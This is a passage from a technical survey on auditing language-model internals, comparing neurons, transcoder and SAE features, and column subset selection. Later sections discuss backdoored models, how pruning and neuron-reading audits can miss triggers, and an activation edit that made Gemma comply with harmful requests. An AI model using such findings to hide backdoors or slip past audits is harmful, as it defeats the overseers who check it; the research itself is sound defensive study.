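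A circuit may also change from one example to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* examined six tasks in five models, and took the 10 percent of neurons with the highest attribution on each example as that example's circuit. Typically, only about 4 percent of a circuit's neurons also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples. Each circuit had 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so roughly 1,000 of them recurred this often. Removing the recurring neurons usually hurt performance, and much more on their own task than on others. However, the choice of neurons depended heavily on the attribution method. When RelP and a version of integrated gradients were used to find circuits for the same task, only 16 percent of the neurons in either circuit appeared in both.

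### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many of the features a transcoder learns are close copies of neurons, even though it can learn any directions that help it predict an MLP layer's output.

The comparison counts each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. As in Llama, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a smooth function. In most strong activations, that sum is large and positive, and the sign of the other sum determines the activation's sign. The inputs that produce the strongest positive and the strongest negative activations lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so they can have unrelated meanings. A column of the activation matrix combines both, so an auditor who selects 717 neurons in a Llama layer has 1,434 units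 to describe.

Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has an input direction, which activates it, and an output direction, which it adds to the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if both directions have a cosine similarity above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between random directions in Gemma 3 4B, it is typically about 0.02, so such matches do not arise by chance.

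In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features accounted for 14 to 59 percent of all feature activations in the second half of each model's layers, with a cutoff of 0.7. They accounted for more than half in 7 of the 13. With a cutoff of 0.6, the range was 38 to 83 percent about two thirds of the way through each model. Neuron features made up a much smaller share of the features themselves, but they were active far more often than the rest.

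A transcoder learns to imitate a layer whose output is a weighted sum of neuron activations, and an obvious way to do this is to copy the most important neurons. The copies therefore support the claim that neurons are the layer's units of computation more than the claim that people can read them. In an SAE trained only to reproduce the MLP's output, about 4 percent of features still matched a neuron at a lower cutoff of 0.5, and these features accounted for 19 percent of the SAE's activations.

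The features that do not match neurons may be less faithful to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in a layer's input affect the output of the real layer and of the transcoder. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two patterns of change had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was about the same using only the features that match neurons, but about 0.05 using only the others.

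They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. The first pairs kept a fixed number of features active on each token. With about 32,000 features in each transcoder, about 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features in each, 22,000 appeared in both, but only 10,500 of those were neuron features. Neuron features made up a much smaller share of the shared features in JumpReLU transcoders, which give each feature its own activation threshold. With 262,000 features in each, about 67,000 appeared in both, but only 13,000 of those were neuron features. Some of the other shared features could be real features that no single neuron represents, and an auditor who reads only neurons could miss them.

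### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

In the same study, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoders as substitutes for the model's MLP layers. For each token, the neuron version keeps only the few dozen strongest activations in each layer. Reconstruction error is the squared error in the layer's output as a fraction of its variance. They measured behaviour with the KL divergence, which is 0 if two models assign the same probability to every possible next token and grows as their predictions diverge.

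Without adjustment, the neuron version of Gemma 3 4B did badly on both reconstruction error and matching the original model's predictions. Its reconstruction error was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The researchers then trained one square matrix per layer to adjust the sum of the kept neurons' outputs. With these matrices, the neuron version matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but its reconstruction error was still substantially higher than theirs. The advantage in predictions also appeared in other models.

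This comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the matrices were trained for both accurate reconstruction and accurate predictions, while the transcoders were not adjusted in this way. It is therefore unclear how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the extra training.

A second result avoids this problem because all the versions compared had the same kind of training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski let the adjustment also use the layer's input, and then gave each neuron an extra output direction, the reconstruction error fell but the predictions did not improve. Part of the reconstruction error evidently lay in directions that had little influence on the model's predictions. An auditor who chose between sets of units by reconstruction error alone could therefore pick the set that preserves the model's behaviour less well.

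### Strong and weak activations

Whether a neuron looks readable depends on which of its activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which unit another excerpt activated. When all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, the model scored about as well on neurons as on transcoder features. When the excerpts covered the whole range of activations, scores fell for both, but noticeably more for neurons.

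The test is also fairly lenient, because it only requires telling two units apart. A neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text could pass if the ten excerpts included some of each. In one case the researchers studied in detail, translating the Russian word for "red" activated three polysemantic neurons in Gemma 3 4B, none of them specific to red. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features that responded specifically to red.

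If the model hardly used its weaker activations, their mixed meanings would matter less. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the selected experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

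That figure may not apply to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the experiment left untouched one expert that processes every token. The post allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss in 23 models and measured how many neurons each needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models have ordinary MLP layers, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent as the models got larger, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The largest model needs roughly 287,000 of its about 1.3 million neurons for a single token.

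Tigges and colleagues also tested how well people or models could describe neurons. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description. Using the description, another model distinguished text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and simulating the neuron's activations is a harder test. When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired this way. They conclude that most neurons have a single or dominant role, although some are genuinely polysemantic.

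Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons extending their role to related patterns. On this view, a neuron that seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture may have a unifying role that the auditor has not yet recognised.

A neuron's output can reveal such a role. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in answers about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, and the neuron's automatic description, based on the text that activates it, does not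 mention "John". In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is encouraging, but an auditor also needs to know when a neuron is active, because that determines when the model uses the concept.

Neurons do much worse on very specific properties in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The best single neuron ranked a text with the pair above one without it 85 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the layer. With eight neurons, this rose to 98 or 99 percent. These results show that the layers contained the information, but not that any neuron was specific to a word pair. To test for specificity, the researchers found the excerpt that most strongly activated the best unit for each pair, and counted how many of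 these excerpts contained the pair.

| Model | Unit | Strongest excerpt contains the word pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neuron | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder feature | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neuron | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder feature, standard training | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder feature, nested training | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | Neuron in a selected expert | 20.1% |

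The 75.6 percent figure comes from a single set of transcoders, and standard training in Qwen gave only 2.6 percent. Transcoders can therefore learn units for specific phrases where neurons do not, but they don't always. The neurons of the mixture-of-experts model did almost as well as the better Qwen transcoder. This kind of model has many more neurons, so more of them can be specialised.

Transcoder features also match neurons least often in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations from neuron features rose from near zero in the first layers to more than half from the middle of the model onward. This agrees with earlier evidence from probes that superposition is strongest near the input. An auditor trying to read single neurons is therefore more likely to succeed in later layers.

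### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Circuits usually start with a behaviour that a researcher has chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together on many prompts, and then worked out what each group did. For each of about ten million prompts, they scored every neuron at the last token by

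|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's preferred next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers and linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. An algorithm then divided this network of links into groups, which the paper calls communities, of at most 128 neurons.

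The researchers tested the groups on new prompts, intervening in some or all of the layers that contained a group's neurons. Removing the group had to change the model's predictions substantially (KL divergence of at least 0.7). Keeping the group while removing the other neurons in those layers had to leave the predictions nearly unchanged (KL divergence of at most 0.2). A third test checked that the model needed those layers, since otherwise a group could pass the second test trivially. In the second and third tests, they also kept a few neurons that were important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

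One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the generally important neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave a median of 0.053. This is strong evidence that a few neurons can perform a complete, easily described function.

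Testing neurons one at a time can fail, as it does for the same group of six. In a sample of 100 prompts, removing any one of them left the KL divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, hardly different from keeping all six, so an auditor who ablated them separately would conclude that none mattered. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

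At least one group passed the tests on 10.3 percent of the new prompts. To pass, a group has to account for the contribution of only one layer, while the rest of the model runs normally. When Shilov and colleagues required a single group to account for at least 12 layers, this coverage fell to 3.3 percent. Some coverage also arises by chance. In a smaller experiment, groups made by shuffling neurons within each layer covered 2.9 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent for the real groups.

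The other 90 percent of predictions may still have small sets of responsible neurons, because the search covers only the last token of each prompt and can miss groups that are rare in the data or share neurons with other groups. But the low coverage limits what an auditor can expect from the groups found so far. A language model classified the groups from one setting of the algorithm, and 42 percent of them mainly completed common phrases. Another 20 percent adjusted the probability of a particular token, usually downward, and only 4 percent retrieved facts, copied from the text or did calculations.

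### Choosing by effect or by variance

These studies give auditors more reason to read neurons but little reason to choose them by column subset selection. Arora et al. and Shilov et al. choose neurons by their estimated effect on an output, and the choice can change with each prompt. Column subset selection uses only the activations and chooses one fixed set of neurons per layer.

Shilov and colleagues also compared ways of scoring neurons for their search, which is the closest available test of this difference. The table shows the share of prompts covered by the groups each scoring method produced.

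| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation times the size of the outgoing weights | 2.7% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |
| Activation, standardised for each neuron | 2.5% |
| Groups from the first row, with neurons shuffled | 2.9% |

Scores without a gradient did no better than the shuffled groups. This does not test column subset selection directly, because each score rates neurons separately and the selection is redone for every prompt. A method that accounts for duplication might do better, but it would still select from the activations alone, and the table suggests that activations contain little information about which neurons produce a particular prediction.

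Column subset selection is likely to miss neurons that matter greatly on only a few tokens. The full group of six neurons for "an" passed the tests on about 0.2 percent of the prompts. If one of these neurons were active mainly on such prompts, it would contribute little to its layer's total variance unless its activations were very large. Selecting columns within each layer also cannot show that the six neurons have the same function, because they are all in different layers.

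Choosing neurons by their effect has different gaps. It requires an output to measure and prompts on which the behaviour occurs, so it can't find a behaviour that the auditor never triggers. It also doesn't reveal what a layer represents but does not use for the measured output. For example, a layer may store information at one token that the model uses only several tokens later, and a score computed only for the next token would not detect it.

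The list of neurons can also become very long. With one setting, Shilov and colleagues found 5,281 groups that each passed on at least ten prompts. These groups share no neurons, so they contain more than 10,000 even if each has only two. At the human expert's pace of 3.6 minutes per neuron, reading 10,000 would take about 600 hours. All the groups from that setting covered only 5.7 percent of the prompts.

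Auditors can also choose neurons by how training changed them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the researchers had deliberately trained into the models. The comparison can use the weights alone, so it works without triggering the behaviour, but it requires access to the original model. Separate tests used neurons chosen by what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

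An auditor could also combine the two approaches by running column subset selection on a table of effects, where each entry is a neuron's activation multiplied by the derivative of some output with respect to that activation. In the table of cities, numbers and arsenic, suppose again that the output has a weight of 10 on neuron 4 and 1 on each of the others. Neuron 4's column of effects then has a squared length of 100, compared with 8, 5 and 13 for neurons 1, 2 and 3. Pivoted QR now picks neuron 4, the arsenic neuron, first instead of last. It picks neuron 3 second, and that neuron responds to both cities and numbers, so even this method would not favour the neurons that are easiest to read.

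## Selecting tokens or directions instead of neurons

If single neurons are hard to interpret, an auditor could instead select tokens, learn directions that each combine a few neurons, or use the layer's principal components. Researchers have tested versions of all three, though rarely to decide what to audit.

### Tokens as the units to read

Running pivoted QR on the transpose of A selects rows, which form the R in a CUR decomposition. Each row belongs to a real token, so the auditor can read that token in its original text. In the table of cities, numbers and arsenic, the rows for "Paris", "Rome" and "seven" tie for the largest sum of squares. If the method starts with "Paris", it then picks "seven" and "arsenic". These three rows rebuild the table exactly, and each is an example of one feature. Column selection on the same table starts with neuron 3, which mixes cities and numbers.

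The rows are easy to interpret here because each token has only one feature. A real token can have many, and its row is their sum. An auditor who gets the token "Paris" can't tell from the row alone whether the layer represents it as a capital, a French word or a name.

Selecting k tokens instead of k neurons doesn't lower the limit on the error either, because A and its transpose have the same singular values. The clear advantage of selecting tokens is that rotating the layer doesn't change which ones pivoted QR picks, apart from ties, because it leaves the inner products between rows unchanged. The method therefore also makes sense in the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful.

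Row selection can also reduce the data needed for training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a selected subset of activations can replace the far larger sets normally used to train SAEs. It describes a common selection rule, farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. Because this rule ignores linear combinations, it would add "three" after "Paris", "seven" and "arsenic", even though the row for "three" is exactly half the row for "seven".

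### A dictionary of observed activations

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) groups activation vectors around real examples. The method subtracts a common centre from each vector and rescales it to length 1, so only direction matters. It then measures the distances between pairs of vectors in a calibration sample and sets a threshold at the p-th percentile of those distances.

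The remaining vectors arrive in batches. A vector within the threshold of an existing exemplar joins the region of the nearest one. Otherwise, it can become a new exemplar, which never moves. Rumbelow also tried representing regions by running averages, but these shifted as the regions grew, and a few regions often absorbed most of the data. The process stops when a full batch, normally 16,384 vectors, produces no new exemplar.

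In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this gave 203 regions with p = 10, 5,129 with p = 2 and 20,295 with p = 1. The dictionary of 5,129 regions took about 5 million tokens to build, while a comparable public SAE took 4 billion. But at the human expert's pace for neurons, reading the 5,129 exemplars would take about 308 hours for this layer alone.

Unlike column subset selection, this method does not favour directions that contribute a lot of variance. If the five tokens in the table arrive in order, we skip the centring, and the threshold is small enough to separate cities from numbers, the exemplars are "Paris", "three" and "arsenic". The arsenic token gets its own region even though it contributes little to the total, as long as it arrives before the process stops.

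The order of arrival affects the result. Reversing the table gives "arsenic", "seven" and "Rome". Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same data in five different orders and matched their regions. A score based on each region's size and how closely its members agree helped predict which regions would recur. In the highest-scoring fifth, the average directions of matched regions had a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with about 0.6 in the lowest-scoring fifth.

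Rumbelow used AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts, to test whether regions correspond to concepts. For each concept, Rumbelow used labelled texts to find the region that best detected it, then tested that region on new texts. The table gives the average score in layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both exemplar partitioning rows use the same 5,796 regions.

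| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled activations | 0.946 |
| Exemplar partitioning, average of a region | 0.937 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.931 |
| SAE feature, selected with the same labelled texts | 0.911 |
| Exemplar partitioning, the exemplar itself | 0.832 |

The region averages beat the SAE features, but counting words works almost as well, so the benchmark may provide little evidence about more abstract concepts. An exemplar comes with a text the auditor can read. A region's average is a better detector, but it may not match any activation the model produces, so the auditor would need to read several members of each region.

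Another experiment, closer to an audit, used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow looked for regions that the trained model's activations reached and the original model's did not, then listed the vocabulary words closest to each region's average. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its four closest words. Finding such a region without knowing the word is harder. The two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained model included one in only 13 models.

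Regions can also separate inputs clearly without much effect on behaviour. In layer 18 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, 99 percent of harmful prompts fell in regions that contained no benign ones. Rumbelow replaced the part of the activations lying along the harmful regions' averages with the corresponding part of the benign average. This made the model comply with 22 percent of harmful requests at layer 18 and 88 percent at layer 14, where the regions separated the prompts less cleanly.

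Reconstructing each token's activation from a single exemplar captured only about 50 percent of the variance in layer 12 with 203 exemplars. Classifiers that used only region membership reached 82 percent of the accuracy of classifiers that used the full activations, rising to 90.5 percent with 20,295 regions.

Adding more regions does not necessarily isolate weaker features. Rumbelow gives the example of colour words in French and English. A coarse dictionary might have one region per colour, and a finer one might split each colour by language, but neither would have a region for French across all colours. A safety-relevant property that always accompanies a stronger one could be just as hard to find.

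### Directions made from a few neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, keep neurons as the building blocks but combine them into features. With one row of A per token, their factorization is

A ≈ YZ.

This has the same form as A = SF, but here the method has to estimate both factors. Y holds the feature strengths, and Z holds the directions, written as weights on neurons.

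The method doesn't allow negative entries in Y, so a feature is either absent or adds its direction to the activations. It also keeps only the largest 1 percent of each feature's weights by absolute value, or about 143 neurons in a Llama-3.1-8B layer. Both these weights and the activations can be negative.

In the table of cities, numbers and arsenic, the three true directions reconstruct the activations exactly, but the first constraint alone would not identify them. We could replace the number direction, (0, 1, 1, 0), with (−0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), because adding half of the city direction recovers the original, and all the strengths would still be zero or positive. But the replacement uses three neurons instead of two, so a preference for sparse directions favours the original.

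The algorithm starts from random matrices. It finds the best Z for the current Y by least squares, updates Y while keeping it nonnegative, removes the small weights from Z, and repeats. Different starting points can lead to different features.

Shafran and colleagues applied this to activations from 200 generated sentences, mostly looking for 100 features per layer. To test a feature's causal effect, they amplified it while Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B continued the phrase "I think that". They tried seven strengths and both signs, and a language model judged whether the text was fluent and expressed the feature's description. The features scored higher than SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. They detected concepts in text about as well as public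 SAEs.

These results are promising, but the comparison with SAEs has weaknesses. Shafran and colleagues trained one set of SAEs, with only 100 features, on the same 200 sentences and found them difficult to train on so little data. For the other set, they drew 100 features at random from public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The methods also steered toward different concepts, since each feature had its own description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

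An auditor reading single neurons might also miss structure that the features reveal. The features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core group raised the model's scores for all seven days, while amplifying Friday's own neurons raised the score for Friday and lowered the scores for the other six. If the core neurons are active together, column subset selection could keep one and rebuild the others from it. But it might drop the neurons that distinguish the days, because each is useful on fewer tokens.

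Experiments with people also support using learned directions in image models. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 481 participants. The directions came from a factorization in which both factors are nonnegative, which suits ReLU layers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that did not, then picked which of two new images also activated it. When the two sets showed similar kinds of objects, participants were right 85.1 percent of the time for learned directions in ResNet50 and 76.2 percent for neurons. In VGG16, they were right 81.5 percent of the time for directions and 77.1 percent for neurons.

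The directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend. However, Colin and colleagues learned each direction from the 300 images that most activated a particular neuron, so the result does not show how easy it would be to recognise directions learned from the whole layer's activations.

### Principal components

Principal components are the singular directions found after subtracting each neuron's average activation, and each can involve every neuron. Dey, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* that AlexNet's principal components are more complete and easier to interpret than its neurons.

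One measure of completeness was the share of variance a set of units explains. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the top 42 principal components explained 80 percent of the variance. Reaching the same share with individual neurons took the 2,782 of 4,096 with the highest variance.

This comparison greatly understates what a subset of neurons can reconstruct. It credits each neuron only with its own variance, not with the variance it can predict in other neurons. The theorem on reading more neurons than the target rank gives a fairer estimate. The best 42 mixes lose at most 20 percent, so some set of 420 neurons loses at most

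421 / (421 − 42) × 20 percent,

or about 22 percent. About a tenth of the layer is therefore enough to reconstruct nearly 78 percent of the variance, though an auditor would still have ten times as many units to read.

Dey and colleagues also measured how much accuracy fell as they removed units in order of variance. In most layers, removing principal components lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. But the top components contain much more variance than the top neurons, so this does not show that they matter more per unit of variance.

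To measure interpretability, the researchers showed 22 people two sequences of images for each unit, one ordered from low to high values and one shuffled. In every layer, people identified the ordered sequence more often on average for principal components than for neurons. This tests whether the images change smoothly, not whether a person can say what the unit represents. The researchers chose the images whose activations across the whole layer were closest to each point along the unit's direction. A single neuron has little influence on that distance, so its sequence could look random even if the neuron has a clear meaning.

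Dey and colleagues first posted the study in 2020 and published the final version in 2025. AlexNet dates from 2012, and its first fully connected layer is unusually easy to compress. In the loss test, Llama-3.1-8B needed nearly all the singular directions of its MLP output, so principal components would reduce an auditor's work much less there than in AlexNet.

Principal components may not match features, even when they compress a layer well. In the table of cities, numbers and arsenic, without subtracting averages, the first singular direction responds to both cities and numbers, and the second gives them opposite signs. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, built a set of image filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Principal components recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, possibly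 because the components must be perpendicular to each other. Independent component analysis, which does not require this, recovered all three.

The rotation experiment in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* supports selecting neurons rather than arbitrary directions. A complete random rotation of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer reduced the number of distinct concepts aligned with single units by 80 percent. This is only indirect evidence against principal components, because they are not random directions.

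### Selecting among SAE features

Column subset selection could also run on a table of SAE feature activations, with one row per token and one column per feature. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) treats BatchTopK, a kind of SAE that selects which features stay active in each batch, as a form of column selection, and limits the candidate features by the size of their columns. The goal is to improve the SAE rather than to reduce the number of features an auditor has to read. No published study appears to have tested column subset selection on SAE features for auditing.

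The main advantage of selecting SAE directions instead of neurons is that the columns would be closer to features. An ideal SAE would turn the four neurons in the table into separate columns for cities, numbers and poisons. Selecting two columns would return cities and numbers, with no risk of choosing a unit that mixes them. But it would still leave out the poisons column, which is the smallest, and the two selected columns couldn't reconstruct it.

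A real SAE also leaves part of the activations unexplained, and no selection of its features can recover any of that part. A low error on the feature table would show only that the chosen features can reconstruct the other features, so the auditor would also have to measure the error against the original activations.

Sparse features are hard to rebuild from each other, too. Suppose two features are each active on 1 percent of tokens, always at strength 1, and each is active on half of the other's active tokens. A linear reconstruction of one from the other captures only about a quarter of its variance. If the features were uncorrelated, it would capture nothing, and pivoted QR on the centred table would rank features by variance. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would then have to be about ten times as strong as one active on one token in 100 to rank equally high.

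Larger SAEs often split one broad feature into several narrower ones, such as separate features for Python and JavaScript instead of one for programming. If the narrower features are active on different tokens, none of them can substitute for the others, so selection can't drop any of them as redundant.

The list could also depend on the particular SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. An auditor could train several SAEs and keep only the features that recur, but this might discard real features that some of the SAEs missed.

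A better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee units that are easier to read. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) compared several ways of describing the hidden state of a transformer that models disease histories. Individual coordinates, with small values set to zero, matched readable rules best, with a median score of 0.751 against 0.699 for SAE features. But those coordinates left 80.9 percent of the variance unexplained, while the SAE left 0.2 percent. Another learned dictionary left 7.5 percent unexplained but scored only 0.300 on matching the rules.

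## What a sample of ordinary inputs leaves out

Column subset selection can choose neurons, tokens or learned features, but it always bases the choice on the inputs in the calibration set. Auditors often look for behaviour that those inputs rarely or never produce, such as a response to one unusual phrase.

### How little a rare neuron counts

Suppose a layer has 14,336 neurons with an average squared activation of 1, so its squared activations add up to about 14,336 per token. One neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a million and zero on the rest. Its squared activation averages 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, which is about 7 parts in a billion of the layer's total. Leaving this neuron out of the subset adds no more than that to the reconstruction error, even if no other neuron can reconstruct any part of it.

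If a neuron fires only on a token that appears once in a million, the calibration set probably won't contain that token. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, a common size for pruning experiments. The chance that the token is missing from those roughly 262,000 tokens is about 77 percent. The neuron's column is then all zeros, so omitting it adds no approximation error and pivoted QR ranks it last. A random draw of 5 percent of the layer's neurons would still include it one time in twenty. In Llama, a silent neuron usually has very small activations instead of exact zeros, but the effect on selection is almost the same.

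If the token does appear once, the neuron's column has length 10, while an average column has length 512. Pivoted QR picks the rare neuron only once every other neuron's leftover is shorter than 10. By then, the squared error for an average neuron is below 0.04 percent of its column's squared length.

A larger sample only partly solves the problem. Three million tokens give a 95 percent chance of including at least one that activates the neuron, but the neuron's expected share of the total is still 7 parts in a billion. Scaling every column to length 1 removes this disadvantage, but it helps any other neuron that was active on a single token just as much, and it can't change a column of zeros.

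### When a whole category is missing

An experiment by Chee and colleagues was more encouraging. They took a VGG-16 network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and halved its computation with the interpolative decomposition, leaving one class out of the images they used for pruning. Without fine-tuning, the network lost only a few percent of its accuracy on the missing class.

Magnitude pruning lost nearly all accuracy on that class. But before fine-tuning, the magnitude-pruned network agreed with the original on only about 10 percent of images, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, so it had failed on the other classes too. Fine-tuning on the other nine classes restored them but not the missing one. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the danger of retraining on incomplete data than about which method chooses better channels.

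The missing class probably survived because it shares channels with the others. If that class were trucks, photographs of cars would still activate channels that respond to wheels and windows. Uniform cuts that halve the computation also leave about 71 percent of the channels. Neither helps with a behaviour that has its own neurons, because no input in the sample activates them.

An input left out of the sample can be missed or misread even if it shares a neuron with inputs in the sample. Suppose we remove "three" and "seven" from the table of cities, numbers and arsenic. Neurons 1 and 3 now have identical columns, neuron 2 never activates, and either {1, 4} or {3, 4} rebuilds the remaining table perfectly. If the method keeps neurons 1 and 4, neither responds when "seven" appears later. If it keeps neurons 3 and 4, neuron 3 does respond, but the coefficients wrongly predict that neuron 1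 is active too, as if the token were a city. An auditor who described neuron 3 from the sample would also call it a city neuron.

In a language model, a gap in the sample did much more damage. Xu and colleagues removed 60 percent of the individual weights of Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, a method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. With C4, a collection of web text, as the calibration set, the model kept 0.4 percent of its original performance on coding tasks. It kept 52.3 percent when the same number of tokens was split equally among general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics. Average accuracy on two commonsense tests did not reveal this difference, because it varied by only 2.85 points across four calibration sets.

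The result shows that compensation does not reliably protect an ability that the sample leaves out, although removing weights differs from selecting neurons, and writing a working program is harder than choosing one of ten labels. The risk also grows with the size of the cut, and an auditor who reads 5 percent of a layer discards the other 95 percent. When Xu and colleagues removed 30 percent of the weights, the mixed sample's advantage over C4, averaged across all four kinds of task, was 4.6 points. When they removed 60 percent, it was 18.8 points.

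### Planted behaviour

Security researchers have studied rare behaviour by planting it in models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or image. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, studied three such networks, one of which identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as the same person. They ran each network on clean inputs, then removed channels from its last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about 4 percent. The trigger's success rate fell from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for speech and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs.

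This is useful for a defender, who wants to remove the backdoor, but worrying for an auditor, who wants to find it. The success rates dropped sharply only after 68 to 82 percent of the channels were removed, so the most active 18 percent were not enough to make any of the three backdoors work reliably. An auditor who read only those channels could easily have missed the backdoor.

*Fine-Pruning* points out that planted behaviour does not always depend on dormant neurons. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the fine-pruning defence, including its fine-tuning step, on an image-captioning model. The trigger still worked between 0.59 and 86.91 percent of the time, depending on the backdoor.

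Some of the neurons involved in a language model's backdoor are already active on ordinary text. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, looked for neurons whose average activation rose sharply or changed sign on harmful requests with a trigger, compared with ordinary prompts and with harmful requests without the trigger. Weakening about 0.1 percent of the neurons cut the backdoors' average success rate from 65.18 to 2.90 percent across five models. In one part of each MLP, they considered only neurons whose average activation without the trigger was already positive. Column subset selection might choose such a neuron, but an auditor who described it from ordinary text would miss its role in the backdoor.

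Triggers can also involve attention heads, which a table of MLP neurons does not include. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models in which a harmless trigger switches the output to another language. Some of the attention heads that the triggers activated were ones the models normally use to represent the output language.

Finding a unit that responds to a trigger may not explain the behaviour, either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used SAE features to study similar language-switching triggers. The features separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but ablating features in attention or MLP layers rarely stopped the model from switching languages. Ablating features in the residual stream could stop it.

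### Choosing neurons from the weights

A neuron that is inactive on the sample still has weights, so one remedy is to choose neurons by their weights instead of their activations. Behera, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *SARATHI* that calibration data biases selection toward neurons that are active on that data and away from neurons that matter for other text. Their method approximates the absolute values of a layer's weights with a low-rank nonnegative factorization, normally of rank 16. A neuron's score is the sum of its weights that exceed the approximation by at least a set threshold. Neurons whose weights follow the common pattern get low scores, and the method removes them.

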